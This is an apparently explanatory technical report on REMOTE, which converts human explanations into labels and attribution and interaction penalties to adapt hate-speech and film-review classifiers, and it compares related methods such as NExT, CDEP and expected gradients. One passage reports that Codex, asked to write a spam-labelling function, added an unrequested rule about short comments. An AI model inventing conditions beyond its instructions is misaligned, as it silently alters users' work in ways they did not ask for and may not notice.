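$$z = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d \le d_{\text{ref}} \\[4pt] \max\left(1 - \dfrac{1}{4}\left(\dfrac{d - d_{\text{ref}}}{|d_{\text{ref}}| + 1}\right)^2,\; 0\right) & \text{if } d > d_{\text{ref}} \end{cases}$$

where $d_{\text{ref}}$ is the distance in the rule and $d$ is the distance in the new sentence. Suppose the rule requires a distance of 1 and the sentence has a distance of 3. The fraction is 2/2 = 1, so the score is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. A distance of 2 would score 0.94, and a distance of 5 would score 0. The formula is more forgiving of looser rules. If the rule allowed a distance of 3, exceeding it by two would cost only 0.06.

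The compositionality module combines scores using Łukasiewicz logic, which extends "and" and "or" to values between 0 and 1:

$$\text{AND}(z_1, z_2) = \max(z_1 + z_2 - 1,\, 0) \qquad \text{OR}(z_1, z_2) = \min(z_1 + z_2,\, 1)$$

If the word match in the same sentence scores 0.9, the two conditions joined by "and" score 0.75 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.65. REMOTE keeps a soft match only if its final score passes a threshold. This was 0.55 for the classifier trained on HatEval, a collection of tweets about immigrants and women, and 0.7 for the one trained on Stormfront. The sentence would count as a match only for the HatEval classifier.

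When conditions are joined with "and", their shortfalls add up, so five conditions that each score 0.9 combine to only 0.5, which is below every threshold that Yao and colleagues used. A careful annotator who lists many conditions therefore gets fewer soft matches than a careless one who lists few. Joining conditions with "or" tends to raise the score instead, and two conditions that each score 0.5 combine to 1.

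Yao and colleagues chose the thresholds by trying values from 0.5 to 0.9 on labelled data from the target domain (2,766 posts for hate speech and 872 sentences for film reviews). The annotation times reported for REMOTE do not include the time people spent labelling this data.

### What the annotators' time produced

Yao and colleagues tested REMOTE on three pairs of datasets. In two of them, a hate-speech classifier had to work on posts from Gab, and in the third, a classifier trained on Amazon music reviews had to work on film reviews. The percentages in the table are the share of matched sentences whose noisy labels were correct.

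| | HatEval to Gab | Stormfront to Gab | Music to film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotation time | 80 min | 94 min | 15 min |
| Sentences people labelled | 212 | 285 | 47 |
| Explanations | 34 | 40 | 29 |
| Strict matches | 329 (75.1%) | 237 (71.7%) | 1,308 (94.2%) |
| Soft matches | 370 (69.2%) | 278 (65.8%) | 1,737 (91.7%) |
| Plain labels for the same time | 394 | 464 | 204 |

Film reviews were quicker to annotate at every step. Annotators took 4 seconds to label a sentence, 2 to inspect the heat-map and 14 to write an explanation, a total of 20 seconds, compared with 42 for hate speech. Most of the time spent on hate speech went to looking for faults. Since few posts revealed one, each HatEval explanation took about 2 minutes 20 seconds of annotation time to obtain, compared with about 30 seconds for film reviews.

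In the hate-speech tests, explanations produced fewer labels than plain labelling would have (329 against 394), and about a quarter of those labels were wrong. Their advantage is that they find more hateful posts. Only about one Gab post in eleven is hateful, so 394 randomly chosen posts would include about 36 hateful ones. The 329 strict matches include about 247, because all the explanations in these tests describe hateful posts. For harmless examples, REMOTE draws 1,400 random posts and assumes that none is hateful, although at one in eleven more than 100 of them would be.

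For film reviews, the explanations produced over six times as many labels as plain labelling, partly because the pool of text was larger, with 67,349 sentences compared with 22,132 Gab posts. Strict rules matched only between 1% and 2% of the pool in all three tests.

Soft matching added surprisingly little, possibly because strict matching already accepted words of the same type. If so, the "depressing" sentence might not need soft matching. The film rules averaged 45 strict matches each, whereas a rule that required the exact words "distressing than attractive" would hardly match anything except its own sentence.

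The extra matches were also much less accurate for hate speech. If the soft matches include all the strict ones, loosening the HatEval rules added 41 posts, of which only about 9 had the right label. About 13 of 41 were right for Stormfront, and about 360 of 429 for film reviews. This supports Yao and colleagues' decision to take labels from strict matches and advice from soft ones in their main experiments.

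However, it doesn't show that the advice is accurate, because Yao and colleagues judged matches only by their labels. If a harmless post has the wrong label, advice to lower the score of "Sweden" could still be right, but advice to raise the score of "failure" would probably do harm. Advice can also be wrong when the label is correct, if the rule matched the right sentence but picked out the wrong word.

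### Earlier methods that produced only labels

Most of this process comes from two earlier methods that used explanations only to produce labels. In BabbleLabble, a 2018 system by Hancock and colleagues, a parser turns each explanation into labelling functions, which are small programs that either label a sentence or abstain. The parser has 200 rule templates and needs no training. It can skip words its rules don't cover, and it returns every interpretation it finds.

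Most of those readings are wrong. For the task of spotting married couples, 30 explanations produced 156 functions, and 10% of them were correct translations. BabbleLabble then filters the functions without using any further labels. It removes any function that mislabels the example its explanation was written for, an earlier version of REMOTE's check. For example, if an annotator writes that "his wife" appears "right before" a name, the parser may interpret "right" as a direction, and the resulting function mislabels the original sentence. BabbleLabble also removes functions that label every sentence the same way or duplicate another function. In the married-couples task, 19 functions survived, and 84% of them were correct.

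The surviving functions often give the same sentence different labels. BabbleLabble estimates how accurate each function is from how often it agrees with the others, then combines their labels into one. A classifier trained on these combined labels can learn cues that the explanations don't mention. For example, in a task about chemicals that cause diseases, it learned to rely on the phrase "could produce a".

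Over three tasks, training with 30 explanations gave an average F1 of 46.6 out of 100. Collecting 60 labels took about as long, and training with those gave an average of 30.2. On the task about married couples, F1 was 50.1 with the explanations, 41.8 with 3,000 labels and 55.0 with 10,000. The benefit was far smaller on a task about proteins, where about 150 labels worked as well as the explanations.

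Hancock and colleagues also found that better parsing hardly mattered. Replacing the parser's output with perfect translations raised the average F1 only from 46.6 to 46.8. A wrong translation could even produce more accurate labels than a correct one. One annotator had written that "husband" right before the first person indicates a marriage, and the function that correctly translated this was accurate 13.6% of the time. Changing "first person" to "second person" raised its accuracy to 66.2%.

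This tolerance probably doesn't extend to REMOTE. A function that finds married couples using the wrong word still supplies useful labels, but a REMOTE rule that uses the wrong word would raise or lower that word's score, and the training penalty would then introduce a new error into the classifier.

Soft matching comes from NExT, which Wang, Qin and colleagues introduced in *Learning from Explanations with Neural Execution Tree* (2019). Two of these researchers later worked on REMOTE. The NExT team noticed that people explain their labels with very specific conditions. An annotator may write that a restaurant review is positive because "fair" comes directly before "price", but a strict rule based on that explanation misses "a fair enough price" and "reasonable price". On TACRED, a dataset about relations between people and organisations, strict rules had a precision of 83.2% but a recall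 of only 13.6%, so their labels were usually right but they missed most of the sentences they should have found.

NExT scores words by similarity and distances by how close they come to satisfying the rule. It combines the scores with the same "and" and "or" formulas as REMOTE. It treats a left or right condition as either met or not met, with no partial score. This makes sense for comparisons, because "more attractive than distressing" has the same words at the same distances as the original example but expresses the opposite judgment.

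On TACRED, NExT reached an F1 of 45.6, compared with 41.4 for the same kind of classifier trained only on strict matches and 30.8 for BabbleLabble's way of merging labels. On SemEval, another relation dataset, the scores were 63.5, 58.0 and 43.9. Most of the benefit came from softening word matching. When Wang and colleagues made word matching strict, F1 on TACRED fell to 41.8, but making distances strict lowered it only to 44.6. Softening distances doesn't seem to matter much in REMOTE either. Without it, F1 fell only from 45.7 to 44.8, which is less than the variation between runs, though Yao and colleagues describe the drop as significant.

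With 170 explanations, NExT did about as well on TACRED as a classifier trained on roughly 2,500 labels, although writing explanations halved the speed of labelling. The explanations came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and the parser translated 84% to 95% of them correctly, depending on the dataset. This is better evidence that people without specialist training can write usable rules than REMOTE's own study provides, though the workers first saw a list of supported predicates and several examples.

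### What a fixed vocabulary leaves out

A lexicon can fail because it lacks a phrase or because it lacks a concept. The missing word "religion" was easy to add, since a suitable function already existed. But if an annotator wants to write that a post is sarcastic, or that its writer quotes an insult in order to condemn it, someone would have to write a new function that detects sarcasm or quotation, which may be as hard as detecting hate speech.

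Hancock and colleagues found that when an explanation produced no correct function, the cause was usually wording the parser did not recognize, such as "the order of appearance is X, Y" for "X comes before Y". Only 4% of these explanations used an unsupported concept, such as the subject of the sentence, and another 2% contained human errors. However, the annotators had a list of supported predicates, so they may never have tried to express anything else.

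Murty, Koh and Liang (2020), in *ExpBERT*, tested what happens when people write more freely. One of their explanations for the married-couples task was that the two people went on a honeymoon. They gave each classifier the same basic representation of a sentence and added what either BabbleLabble's parser or BERT made of the explanations:

| Information added to the classifier | F1, married couples | F1, chemicals and diseases |
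|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9 | 49.7 |
| Free explanations, read by the parser | 53.6 | 49.1 |
| Explanations written to suit the parser | 58.3 | 49.7 |
| Free explanations, read by BERT, one number each | 58.4 | 49.7 |
| Free explanations, read by BERT, 768 numbers each | 63.5 | 52.4 |

The parser got almost nothing from the free explanations. BERT did better because Murty and colleagues used a version trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, so it can connect the idea of a honeymoon with a sentence that never uses the word. But not all of the last row's advantage comes from understanding the explanations. With one number per explanation, BERT only matched the parser on explanations that suited the parser. When the researchers replaced words in the explanations with random ones, the 768-number version still scored 56.4 on married couples, keeping about a third of the full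 gain.

ExpBERT also can't supply what REMOTE needs, because its numbers measure how well an explanation fits a sentence but don't identify the words the advice should apply to. *Talking Back* (2025), a discussion of how people can explain things to AI systems, describes a similar trade-off. Free text lets users introduce concepts that a system hasn't already encoded, but the main difficulty is building those explanations into the system's memory and learning.

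### Language models in place of the grammar

A language model could translate explanations without a hand-made grammar. In an early attempt, *Teach me how to Label* (Papanikolaou, 2021) trained the language model T5 to turn English descriptions into Python labelling functions. The dataset had only 193 such pairs for training and testing, so the best version also trained on CoNaLa, a general collection of English descriptions paired with Python code. About 5% of that version's outputs matched the reference program exactly, and its outputs scored 39 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures average textual overlap with the reference. Neither figure measures how many programs worked, because the same check can be coded in many ways.

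In *ScriptoriumWS*, first presented in 2023, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested labelling functions written by Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, on six datasets. In one version, the prompt included plain-English rules of thumb based on existing hand-written functions. The average function then labelled between 30% and 78% of the examples, compared with between 1% and 24% for the hand-written ones. Accuracy was equal for news topics but lower on the other five datasets, including spam text messages, where it was 82.1% instead of 97.3%.

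One of the generated programs suggests a reason for caution. The prompt explained that spam comments on YouTube mention "my channel", ask people to subscribe, link to other channels or make requests. Codex wrote checks for these, but it also added an unrequested rule that any other comment shorter than ten characters is not spam. In a labelling function, an invented condition adds some wrong labels, which other functions may outvote. In a REMOTE rule, it would correct the model on sentences the annotator never had in mind. A grammar may fail to translate an explanation, but it is much less likely to add conditions to it.

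Keeping REMOTE's list of predicates would limit this risk. In *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?*, Brunello, Geatti and colleagues (2025) split translation from English to logic into two steps, choosing a vocabulary and expressing the sentence in it. Earlier estimates of GPT-4's accuracy ranged from about 52% to about 80%, and they attribute this range partly to tests that mixed the two steps and scored answers badly. They gave models the vocabulary and used a logic solver to check whether each translation was equivalent to the correct one. Chat models, including GPT-4o mini and o3-mini, then translated well. A vocabulary also helped in *Advancing Natural Language Formalization to First Order Logic with Fine-tuned LLMs* (2025), where a Flan-T5-XXL model was right 55% of the time without a list of predicates and 70% with an imperfect one.

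REMOTE's 83 predicates are such a list. A language model that translated explanations into these predicates could probably handle most unfamiliar wording, and the existing check against the original sentence would still apply. It still couldn't represent sarcasm, because there is no predicate for it.

Another option is to drop the rule and have a language model judge each example directly, as *Language Models in the Loop* (2022) does by using a prompted model as the labelling function. The model could in principle answer a question about sarcasm. Huang and colleagues object that this requires a model call for every example, whereas a program can be reused without further calls, and people can inspect and repair it. REMOTE would also need the model to identify the words that fill X and Z. A current model could presumably do this, but these studies test only whether models can label examples.

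Lam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation*, also do without the human explanation. Their system, EXPONA, prompts a language model for rules using a description of the task, adds small classifiers and other kinds of labelling function, and filters out unreliable ones using a small labelled dataset. On eleven text datasets, its functions covered 98.9% of the examples on average. They note that the rules earlier systems obtained from language models were often shallow and relied on individual words or local patterns. A more basic obstacle to correcting a particular classifier is that a description of the task contains no information about which words that classifier misuses, so a person or another program still has to inspect its behaviour.

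Language models can also translate instructions into penalties. In *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a user might warn an agent not to bump into plants. A language model extracts the objects to avoid and turns them into simple propositions, and a monitor penalises the agent whenever it violates one. Like REMOTE, this method turns a sentence into a training signal, but the penalty depends on what the agent does and needs no attribution scores.

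## How does the training loss change the way features interact?

By this stage, each matched sentence has a noisy label and some refinement advice. Yao and colleagues fine-tune the source model on both together, using the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}' + \alpha\,\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{attr}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{inter}}\big)$$

$\mathcal{L}'$ is the ordinary classification loss on the noisy labels. The other two terms measure how far the network's scores are from the advice:

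$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attr}} = \sum_{c}\sum_{p}\big(\phi^c(p;x) - t^c_p\big)^2 \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{inter}} = \sum_{c}\sum_{\{p,q\}}\big(\psi^c(p,q;x) - \tau^c_{p,q}\big)^2$$

Here $\phi^c$ and $\psi^c$ are the attribution and interaction scores for category $c$, which the software recalculates as the network changes. The targets $t$ and $\tau$ are 0 if the annotator wanted the score to go down and 1 if they wanted it to go up. The number $\alpha$ sets the weight of the advice. (It has nothing to do with the fraction $\alpha$ in integrated gradients.)

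Suppose that in one post "Sweden" has an attribution score of 0.4 for the category "hateful" and an interaction score of 0.1 with "failure". The advice is to lower the attribution score and raise the interaction score. The scores are 0.4 and 0.9 away from their targets of 0 and 1. With $\alpha$ at 0.007, the squares of these gaps add 0.007 × (0.16 + 0.81), or about 0.0068, to the loss.

That penalty is tiny next to the classification loss, which is 0.51 if the classifier gives the noisy label a probability of 60%. But the classification loss falls to 0.01 when that probability reaches 99%, and by then the penalty is nearly as large. So the advice probably matters most late in training, when the network already fits the labels but could still fit them in several ways. In the hate-speech tests, Yao and colleagues also give the labels extra weight by counting each hateful example ten times as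 heavily as a harmless one, because hateful examples are rarer.

For the classifier moved from Stormfront to Gab, an $\alpha$ of 0.007 gave the best F1, 51.1 out of 100, compared with 50.0 without the penalty. Values of 0.02 and 0.03 gave a slightly lower F1 than no penalty. All these differences are within the variation between training runs.

### What targets of 0 and 1 mean

An interaction target of 0 means that the two phrases should contribute independently. "Sweden" should add the same amount to the hate score whether "failure" is present or masked. Both words can still have a large effect on the score, as long as their effects are additive.

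A target of 1 is harder to interpret. If the classifier's output is a probability, an occlusion interaction score can lie between −2 and 2. It is 1 when, for example, the classifier is certain of hate with both phrases present and certain of no hate when either is missing. Few real posts fit this pattern, because the other words provide evidence too. The target is better understood as the direction in which training moves the score, and the small $\alpha$ keeps the network from moving it all the way to 1.

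Even if the targets are meant only as directions, they can move a score the wrong way. A score of −0.3 that an annotator wants to decrease would rise towards 0. If the outputs are raw scores instead of probabilities, a word might already have a score of 3, and advice to increase it would pull it down to 1. Yao and colleagues write only of a "prediction score", which could mean either. There is also no target of −1, which negation seems to need, since "not" should make "good" count against a positive rating. With two categories, an annotator can instead ask for a stronger interaction in favour of "negative".

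A more serious problem arises when one phrase has both kinds of target, as in the example above. By definition, the interaction score is the attribution score of "Sweden" in the full sentence minus its score with "failure" masked. Fixing two of these numbers fixes the third:

| | Now | At both targets |
|---|---|---|
| "Sweden", with "failure" present | 0.4 | 0 |
| "Sweden", with "failure" masked | 0.3 | −1 |
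| Interaction score | 0.1 | 1 |

A network that met both targets would treat "Sweden" as overwhelming evidence against hate whenever "failure" was missing. The annotator surely meant that "Sweden" should count for nothing by itself but for something in combination with "failure". That would require "Sweden" to have a positive attribution score in the full sentence, which the attribution penalty penalizes. If training could change the top two rows separately, its first step would raise this score despite the penalty, because the interaction gap is larger than the attribution gap. Applying the target of 0 to the sentence with "failure" masked would avoid the conflict. The conflict may rarely have arisen in practice, because most matched sentences have only one target.

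Reducing advice to "up" or "down" also discards how strong the effect should be. An annotator may think that "long" should count slightly against a film, but the only available targets are no effect and the largest effect. The penalty pushes harder when a score is further from its target, so a score of 0.1 is pushed upwards more than a score of 0.8, whatever the annotator thought of either. One remedy is to compare relative sizes. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) removes the dependence on absolute scale by normalising both the network's integrated-gradients scores and the desired scores, but someone still has to supply the desired proportions. *Where Not to Learn* (2026) keeps a similar penalty but treats the human account as weak and possibly incomplete guidance.

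### What the penalty costs

The penalty raises the time per iteration by about two thirds, from about 30 to 50 seconds. Yao and colleagues ran each experiment on a single graphics card. They don't define an iteration, but it is very unlikely to be one batch of 32 sentences, because such a card processes a batch much faster than that.

Scoring only the phrases that a rule names takes much less computation. A post of 30 words contains 435 pairs of words. Scoring them all by occlusion would take 466 different outputs (one for the full post, 30 with one word masked and 435 with two masked), whereas scoring a single pair takes four. But the penalty doesn't constrain the scores of phrases that no rule names. If the classifier stops relying on "Sweden" and starts relying on "Stockholm", the explanation loss for that post does not change.

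### Penalising gradients

The oldest penalty of this kind for neural networks needs no masking at all. Ross and colleagues mark the features that should be irrelevant and penalise the output's sensitivity to them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}} = \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat{y}_{nk}\Big)^2$$

$A_{nd}$ is 1 if feature $d$ is irrelevant in example $n$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the probability of category $k$. In the toy images, marking the four corners as irrelevant made the network switch to the rule about the top row. The switch required annotations on about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, but on only 50 images when every training batch included annotated ones.

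They also built Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The square's shade reveals the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. An ordinary network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images, compared with 96% on a test without decoys. Penalising the gradients on the squares overcame the problem.

To reduce a gradient penalty, training has to differentiate a derivative, usually by double backpropagation. Ordinary backpropagation works backwards through the network to find how each number affects the output. In double backpropagation, the software records this backward pass, computes the penalty from the result, and then runs a second backward pass through the whole record. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) points out that this never requires the full table of second derivatives,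 which would be far too large to store. If the penalty concerns the gradient in only one direction, a single forward pass can calculate it, so the extra backward pass is unnecessary.

Integrated Hessians fails on ReLU networks because their second derivatives with respect to the inputs are zero. This isn't a problem for the training loss, because training adjusts the weights, not the inputs. For example, if a network computes $w_2\,\text{ReLU}(w_1 x)$ and the unit is active, the gradient with respect to $x$ is $w_1w_2$. Changing $x$ slightly doesn't affect this gradient, but changing the weights does.

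A feature can be important even when its gradient is small. Suppose a network's output equals a feature's strength up to 1 and then stays at 1. At a strength of 2, the gradient is zero, so the penalty is zero, yet removing the feature would reduce the output from 1 to 0. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, call this saturation and recommend integrated gradients instead, because they also include the gradients at lower strengths, where the output is still rising.

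The difficulty is the price. Integrated gradients typically needs 20 to 300 gradient calculations per input. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, cite an experiment by Liu and Avci in which it made training thirty times slower. Erion and colleagues' answer, expected gradients, replaces the integral and the fixed neutral input with an average over random choices:

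$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,u}\left[(x_i - x_i')\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + u(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

$x'$ is a randomly chosen training example and $u$ is a random fraction between 0 and 1. Training uses just one draw of $x'$ and $u$ per input, which takes one extra gradient calculation. A single draw gives a poor estimate, but the errors tend to cancel over thousands of steps, much as they do when the loss is estimated from small batches.

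The errors don't cancel completely in a squared penalty like REMOTE's. The average squared gap of a noisy estimate equals the true squared gap plus the variance of the estimate, so the network can also lower the penalty by making its gradients more uniform. Hesse and colleagues found that penalties using a single draw were less effective than those using proper integrated gradients. They propose removing a network's bias terms (the constants each layer adds), so that doubling the input doubles the output. Integrated gradients from an all-zero input then equals each feature's value times its gradient, which takes one pass. Accuracy fell surprisingly little in their tests. But BERT's attention layers don't scale this way, so the shortcut would not work for REMOTE's main classifiers.

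Erion and colleagues also used penalties that relate features to one another without setting a target for any of them. To predict how leukaemia patients' cells respond to drugs, they penalised differences between the attribution scores of genes that work together. This improved predictions, but using a randomised gene network did not, so the biological knowledge itself must have helped. A similar penalty for neighbouring pixels made an image classifier more robust to noise but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 93% to 85%. Neither penalty concerns interactions in this report's sense, because two genes can have equal scores whether or not either changes the other's effect.

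### Scoring groups of features in a forward pass

Rieger and colleagues avoid double backpropagation with a method they call contextual decomposition explanation penalisation (CDEP). It splits the network's output before the final conversion to probabilities, $g(x)$, into two parts:

$$g(x) = \beta_S(x) + \gamma_S(x)$$

$\beta_S$ is the contribution of a chosen group of features $S$, and $\gamma_S$ is everything else. The software makes this split at the input and carries both parts through each layer using rules specific to that kind of layer. Suppose the group contributes 2 to a ReLU unit and the other features contribute −3. The unit outputs 0, and the usual rule divides that into 2 for the group and −2 for the rest. An annotator can then give a target to any group, and training minimises

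$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CDEP}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\sum_{i}\sum_{S}\big\lVert \beta_S(x_i) - \text{expl}_{i,S}\big\rVert_1$$

after converting the $\beta$ scores to a scale from 0 to 1. The double bars stand for the sum of absolute differences over the categories.

In CDEP, a single feature's score is meant to describe what that feature contributes in isolation, so CDEP fits the "Sweden" problem better than REMOTE's attribution penalty does. A person could ask for "Sweden" to score 0 alone and for the group of "Sweden" and "failure" to score highly, without conflict. The group's score includes the separate effects of both words, so isolating the interaction requires subtracting those effects.

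Because $\beta$ comes from a forward pass, ordinary backpropagation can reduce the penalty. Rieger and colleagues give two further advantages. Someone who trains only the last layers can skip all gradient calculations for the earlier ones, and the method should need little extra memory, whereas gradient penalties more than double it. Their own measurements on Decoy MNIST are less flattering:

| | No penalty | Gradient penalty | Expected gradients | CDEP |
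|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per epoch | 4.7 | 11.2 | 17.8 | 17.1 |
| Peak memory (GB) | 0.027 | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.068 |
| Accuracy, Decoy MNIST | 60.1% | 99.0% | 97.8% | 97.2% |
| Accuracy, ColorMNIST | 0.2% | 0.2% | 10.0% | 31.0% |

CDEP was slower than the gradient penalty and used the most memory of all the methods. Rieger and colleagues expected the methods' relative speed and memory use to change with larger networks, and they reported that expected gradients was too slow and used too much memory to test on their skin-cancer images. Erion and colleagues disputed that report in a later version of their paper. When they trained the whole skin-cancer network, expected gradients was faster than CDEP and used less memory, and CDEP could not handle batches of more than four images. They attribute CDEP's reported speed to Rieger and colleagues freezing the early layers and calculating those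 layers' outputs in advance.

Erion and colleagues say CDEP is likely to be the method that needs less computation if only a few groups need scores, only part of the network needs training, and decomposition rules exist for all its layers. REMOTE's rules would meet the first condition. The third is a bigger obstacle because someone has to write a decomposition rule for each type of layer. Erion and colleagues say this may be difficult or impossible for some networks, such as attention-based ones, the family that includes BERT. Gradient methods, by contrast, work on any network that standard software can differentiate.

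### What CDEP changed in the original experiments

ColorMNIST is the clearest test of whether a penalty can move a network from relying on single features to relying on combinations. Each digit has its own colour in the training images, and the colours are inverted in the test images. The unpenalised network relied so heavily on colour that its test accuracy was close to zero, well below the 10% expected from guessing. A single pixel reveals a digit's colour but not its shape, so Rieger and colleagues penalised the contributions of randomly sampled single pixels. This left groups of pixels as the only evidence the network could use without incurring a large penalty.

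This raised accuracy to 31.0%, and stronger penalties raised it more. With expected gradients, the network gave every image the same answer, so its accuracy was 10.0%. That failure makes sense if a pixel's score includes what it contributes together with its neighbours, since pushing every such score to zero removes shape along with colour. Still, 31% is a poor result for reading digits, and Rieger and colleagues point out that converting the images to greyscale would solve this artificial problem.

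The skin-cancer experiment used 21,654 images. A program located the coloured patches by looking for regions unlike typical white skin, and CDEP penalised any importance the network gave them. These are the F1 scores, averaged over three runs:

| Training | Test images without patches | All test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary, without the patch images | 0.59 | 0.58 |
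| Gradient penalty | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| CDEP | 0.61 | 0.60 |

Discarding the training images with patches achieved about half of CDEP's improvement or more. The comparison with the gradient penalty isn't quite fair, because memory limits forced the researchers to use small batches and kept them from tuning its settings properly. CDEP also corrected only what the researchers specified. Networks trained with and without CDEP both learned to use rulers, which appear in roughly 13% of the cancerous images and 5% of the harmless ones because doctors like to show the size of a lesion they are worried about.

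For COMPAS, a set of American criminal records used to predict reoffending, Rieger and colleagues did something less expected and made the network rely *more* on race and its interactions with other features. They measured how many people who did not reoffend the network would have sent to prison:

| | Accuracy | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.8% | 47% | 22% |
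| Race hidden | 68.5% | 44% | 23% |
| CDEP | 68.8% | 39% | 20% |

They reason that the other features are distributed differently in the two groups. For instance, Black defendants have a different age profile, so a network has to take race into account when interpreting age, which is an interaction in the sense used here. The results are consistent with that explanation, although the rates for Black defendants varied by 3 or 4 percentage points between runs. Black defendants who did not reoffend were also still nearly twice as likely as white ones to be misjudged.

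The text experiments planted false clues in film reviews and penalised the network for relying on them. When "text" appeared in every positive training review and "video" in every negative one, CDEP raised accuracy on clean reviews from 56.6% to 75.4%. Accuracy rose from 57.8% to 68.2% with "a" and "the" as the clues, and from 64.2% to 78.0% with "she" and "he", counting only reviews that contain one of the pronouns. The researchers knew every false clue in advance and only had to specify that single words should have zero importance, so these results do not show whether CDEP can teach a network how two words combine.

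### Changing interactions without human explanations

Many networks are already trained with dropout, which acts as a mild penalty on interactions. At each training step, dropout switches off each input or internal unit with probability $p$. Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2021) observe in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* that a combination of $k$ inputs stays intact with probability $(1-p)^k$. If $p$ is one half, a single word is kept half the time, a pair a quarter of the time and a set of four only 6% of the time. The network therefore learns larger combinations more slowly.

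Dropout suppresses large combinations of features, which helps when the combinations are accidents of the data and does harm when they are real. Lengerich and colleagues added an artificial category to a collection of newsgroup posts. The network could recognise this category only by using one, two or three extra features together. The best dropout rate was 0.375 with one extra feature, 0.25 with two and 0.125 with three. Two other common ways of restraining networks, stopping training early and keeping the weights small, did not specifically suppress large combinations.

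Deng, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*, proposed a more adjustable method, and most of them returned to it four years later. They sort interactions between two features by order, meaning the number of *other* features that are present. A low-order interaction appears with little context, and a high-order one with nearly all of it. To isolate a range of orders, they compare the network's outputs on a smaller and a larger part of the same input:

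$$\Delta u(r_1,r_2) = \mathbb{E}\left[v(S_2) - \frac{r_2}{r_1}\,v(S_1)\right]$$

$S_1$ is a random set containing a fraction $r_1$ of the features, $S_2$ adds features to $S_1$ to reach a fraction $r_2$, and $v$ is the output when only the features in a given set are visible. Suppose an image has ten regions, each of which independently adds 1 to the output. If $r_1$ is 0.2 and $r_2$ is 0.5, the outputs are 2 and 5. The first is scaled by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so the difference is 5 − 2.5 × 2 = 0. Independent contributions cancel, so any remaining difference comes from interactions. The range of interaction orders is only approximate, since some interactions of order lower than $r_1$ also remain.

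One loss encourages these interactions by training the network to give the right answer from $\Delta u$ alone. Another suppresses them by making the answer from $\Delta u$ as uncertain as possible. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, used these losses to train networks that favoured low-, middle- or high-order interactions. The first two columns below are for an image classifier, and the last is for a small network trained on census data. Adversarial accuracy is accuracy on inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes.

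| Network | Training loss | Gap between training and test loss | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-order | 0.093 | 0.384 | 44.7% |
| Ordinary | 0.004 | 0.580 | 39.3% |
| High-order | 0.004 | 0.761 | 2.0% |

Deng and colleagues conclude that low-order interactions help networks generalise and resist adversarial attacks, while high-order ones help them fit the training data and recognise overall shape. Here, "generalise" means having a smaller gap between training and test loss, but accuracy on ordinary test data was similar for all the networks. The effect on adversarial accuracy was much weaker on their other tabular dataset, where the same three kinds of network scored 28.9%, 25.9% and 20.6%.

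These results suggest a possible problem for REMOTE. Its occlusion interaction score leaves every other word in place, so it measures interactions of the highest order. Advice to strengthen an interaction would then strengthen the kind associated with fragile networks in these tests. The effect may be negligible, though, because a few dozen rules about particular phrases change a network far less than reshaping all its interactions does, and Deng and colleagues tested robustness only on tabular data. One way to find out would be to average the score over a few smaller contexts.

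It can also be hard to remove an interaction that helps with the task. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) penalises all departures from simple addition and tracks how strongly each feature interacts with the others during training. In a test on Californian house prices, some interactions weakened quickly, while others gradually returned late in training or reappeared in sudden spikes because the task loss kept recreating them. Attribution scores calculated after training could not have shown which interactions would be hard to remove. REMOTE already computes an interaction score for every pair with a target, so recording those scores at each step would show, with almost no extra computation, whether the network's interactions were changing as advised.

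## Did written explanations improve hate-speech and sentiment classifiers?

In Yao and colleagues' experiments, REMOTE improved classifiers more than ordinary labels did for the same annotation time. Most of the improvement came from the noisy labels, though. The penalties on attribution and interaction scores added at most about two points of F1, which is hard to distinguish from the variation between training runs.

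Yao and colleagues trained hate-speech classifiers on either 9,000 HatEval tweets or about 7,900 Stormfront posts, then tested them on 2,767 posts from Gab. They trained sentiment classifiers on 3,000 music reviews and tested them on 1,821 sentences from film reviews. They used four networks, all designed in 2019 or earlier: BERT-Base, BERT-Large, RoBERTa-Base (a variant of BERT trained differently) and a BiLSTM (an older, smaller type of network that reads a sentence in both directions).

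The researchers report F1 on the new kind of text (target F1) and on the old kind (source F1). For hate speech, they also report FPRD, a measure of bias against identity groups. Each F1 score is an average over three training runs that start from the same source model and differ only in the order of the training data.

### REMOTE against ordinary labels

For comparison, Yao and colleagues fine-tuned each classifier on randomly chosen texts from the target domain with correct labels, using as many texts as annotators could have labelled in the time it took to collect the explanations. They tried plain fine-tuning and two versions that discouraged the network from changing too much, one by penalising changes to its parameters (L2 regularisation) and the other by penalising changes to its outputs (distillation). As a reference point, they also fine-tuned each classifier on the whole target training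 set with correct labels.

These are the target F1 scores out of 100. The third column shows whichever of the three equal-time baselines did best.

| | Before | Best equal-time baseline | REMOTE | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large, HatEval to Gab | 31.4 | 43.3 | 46.1 | 52.5 |
| BERT-Large, Stormfront to Gab | 41.9 | 48.8 | 52.2 | 53.8 |
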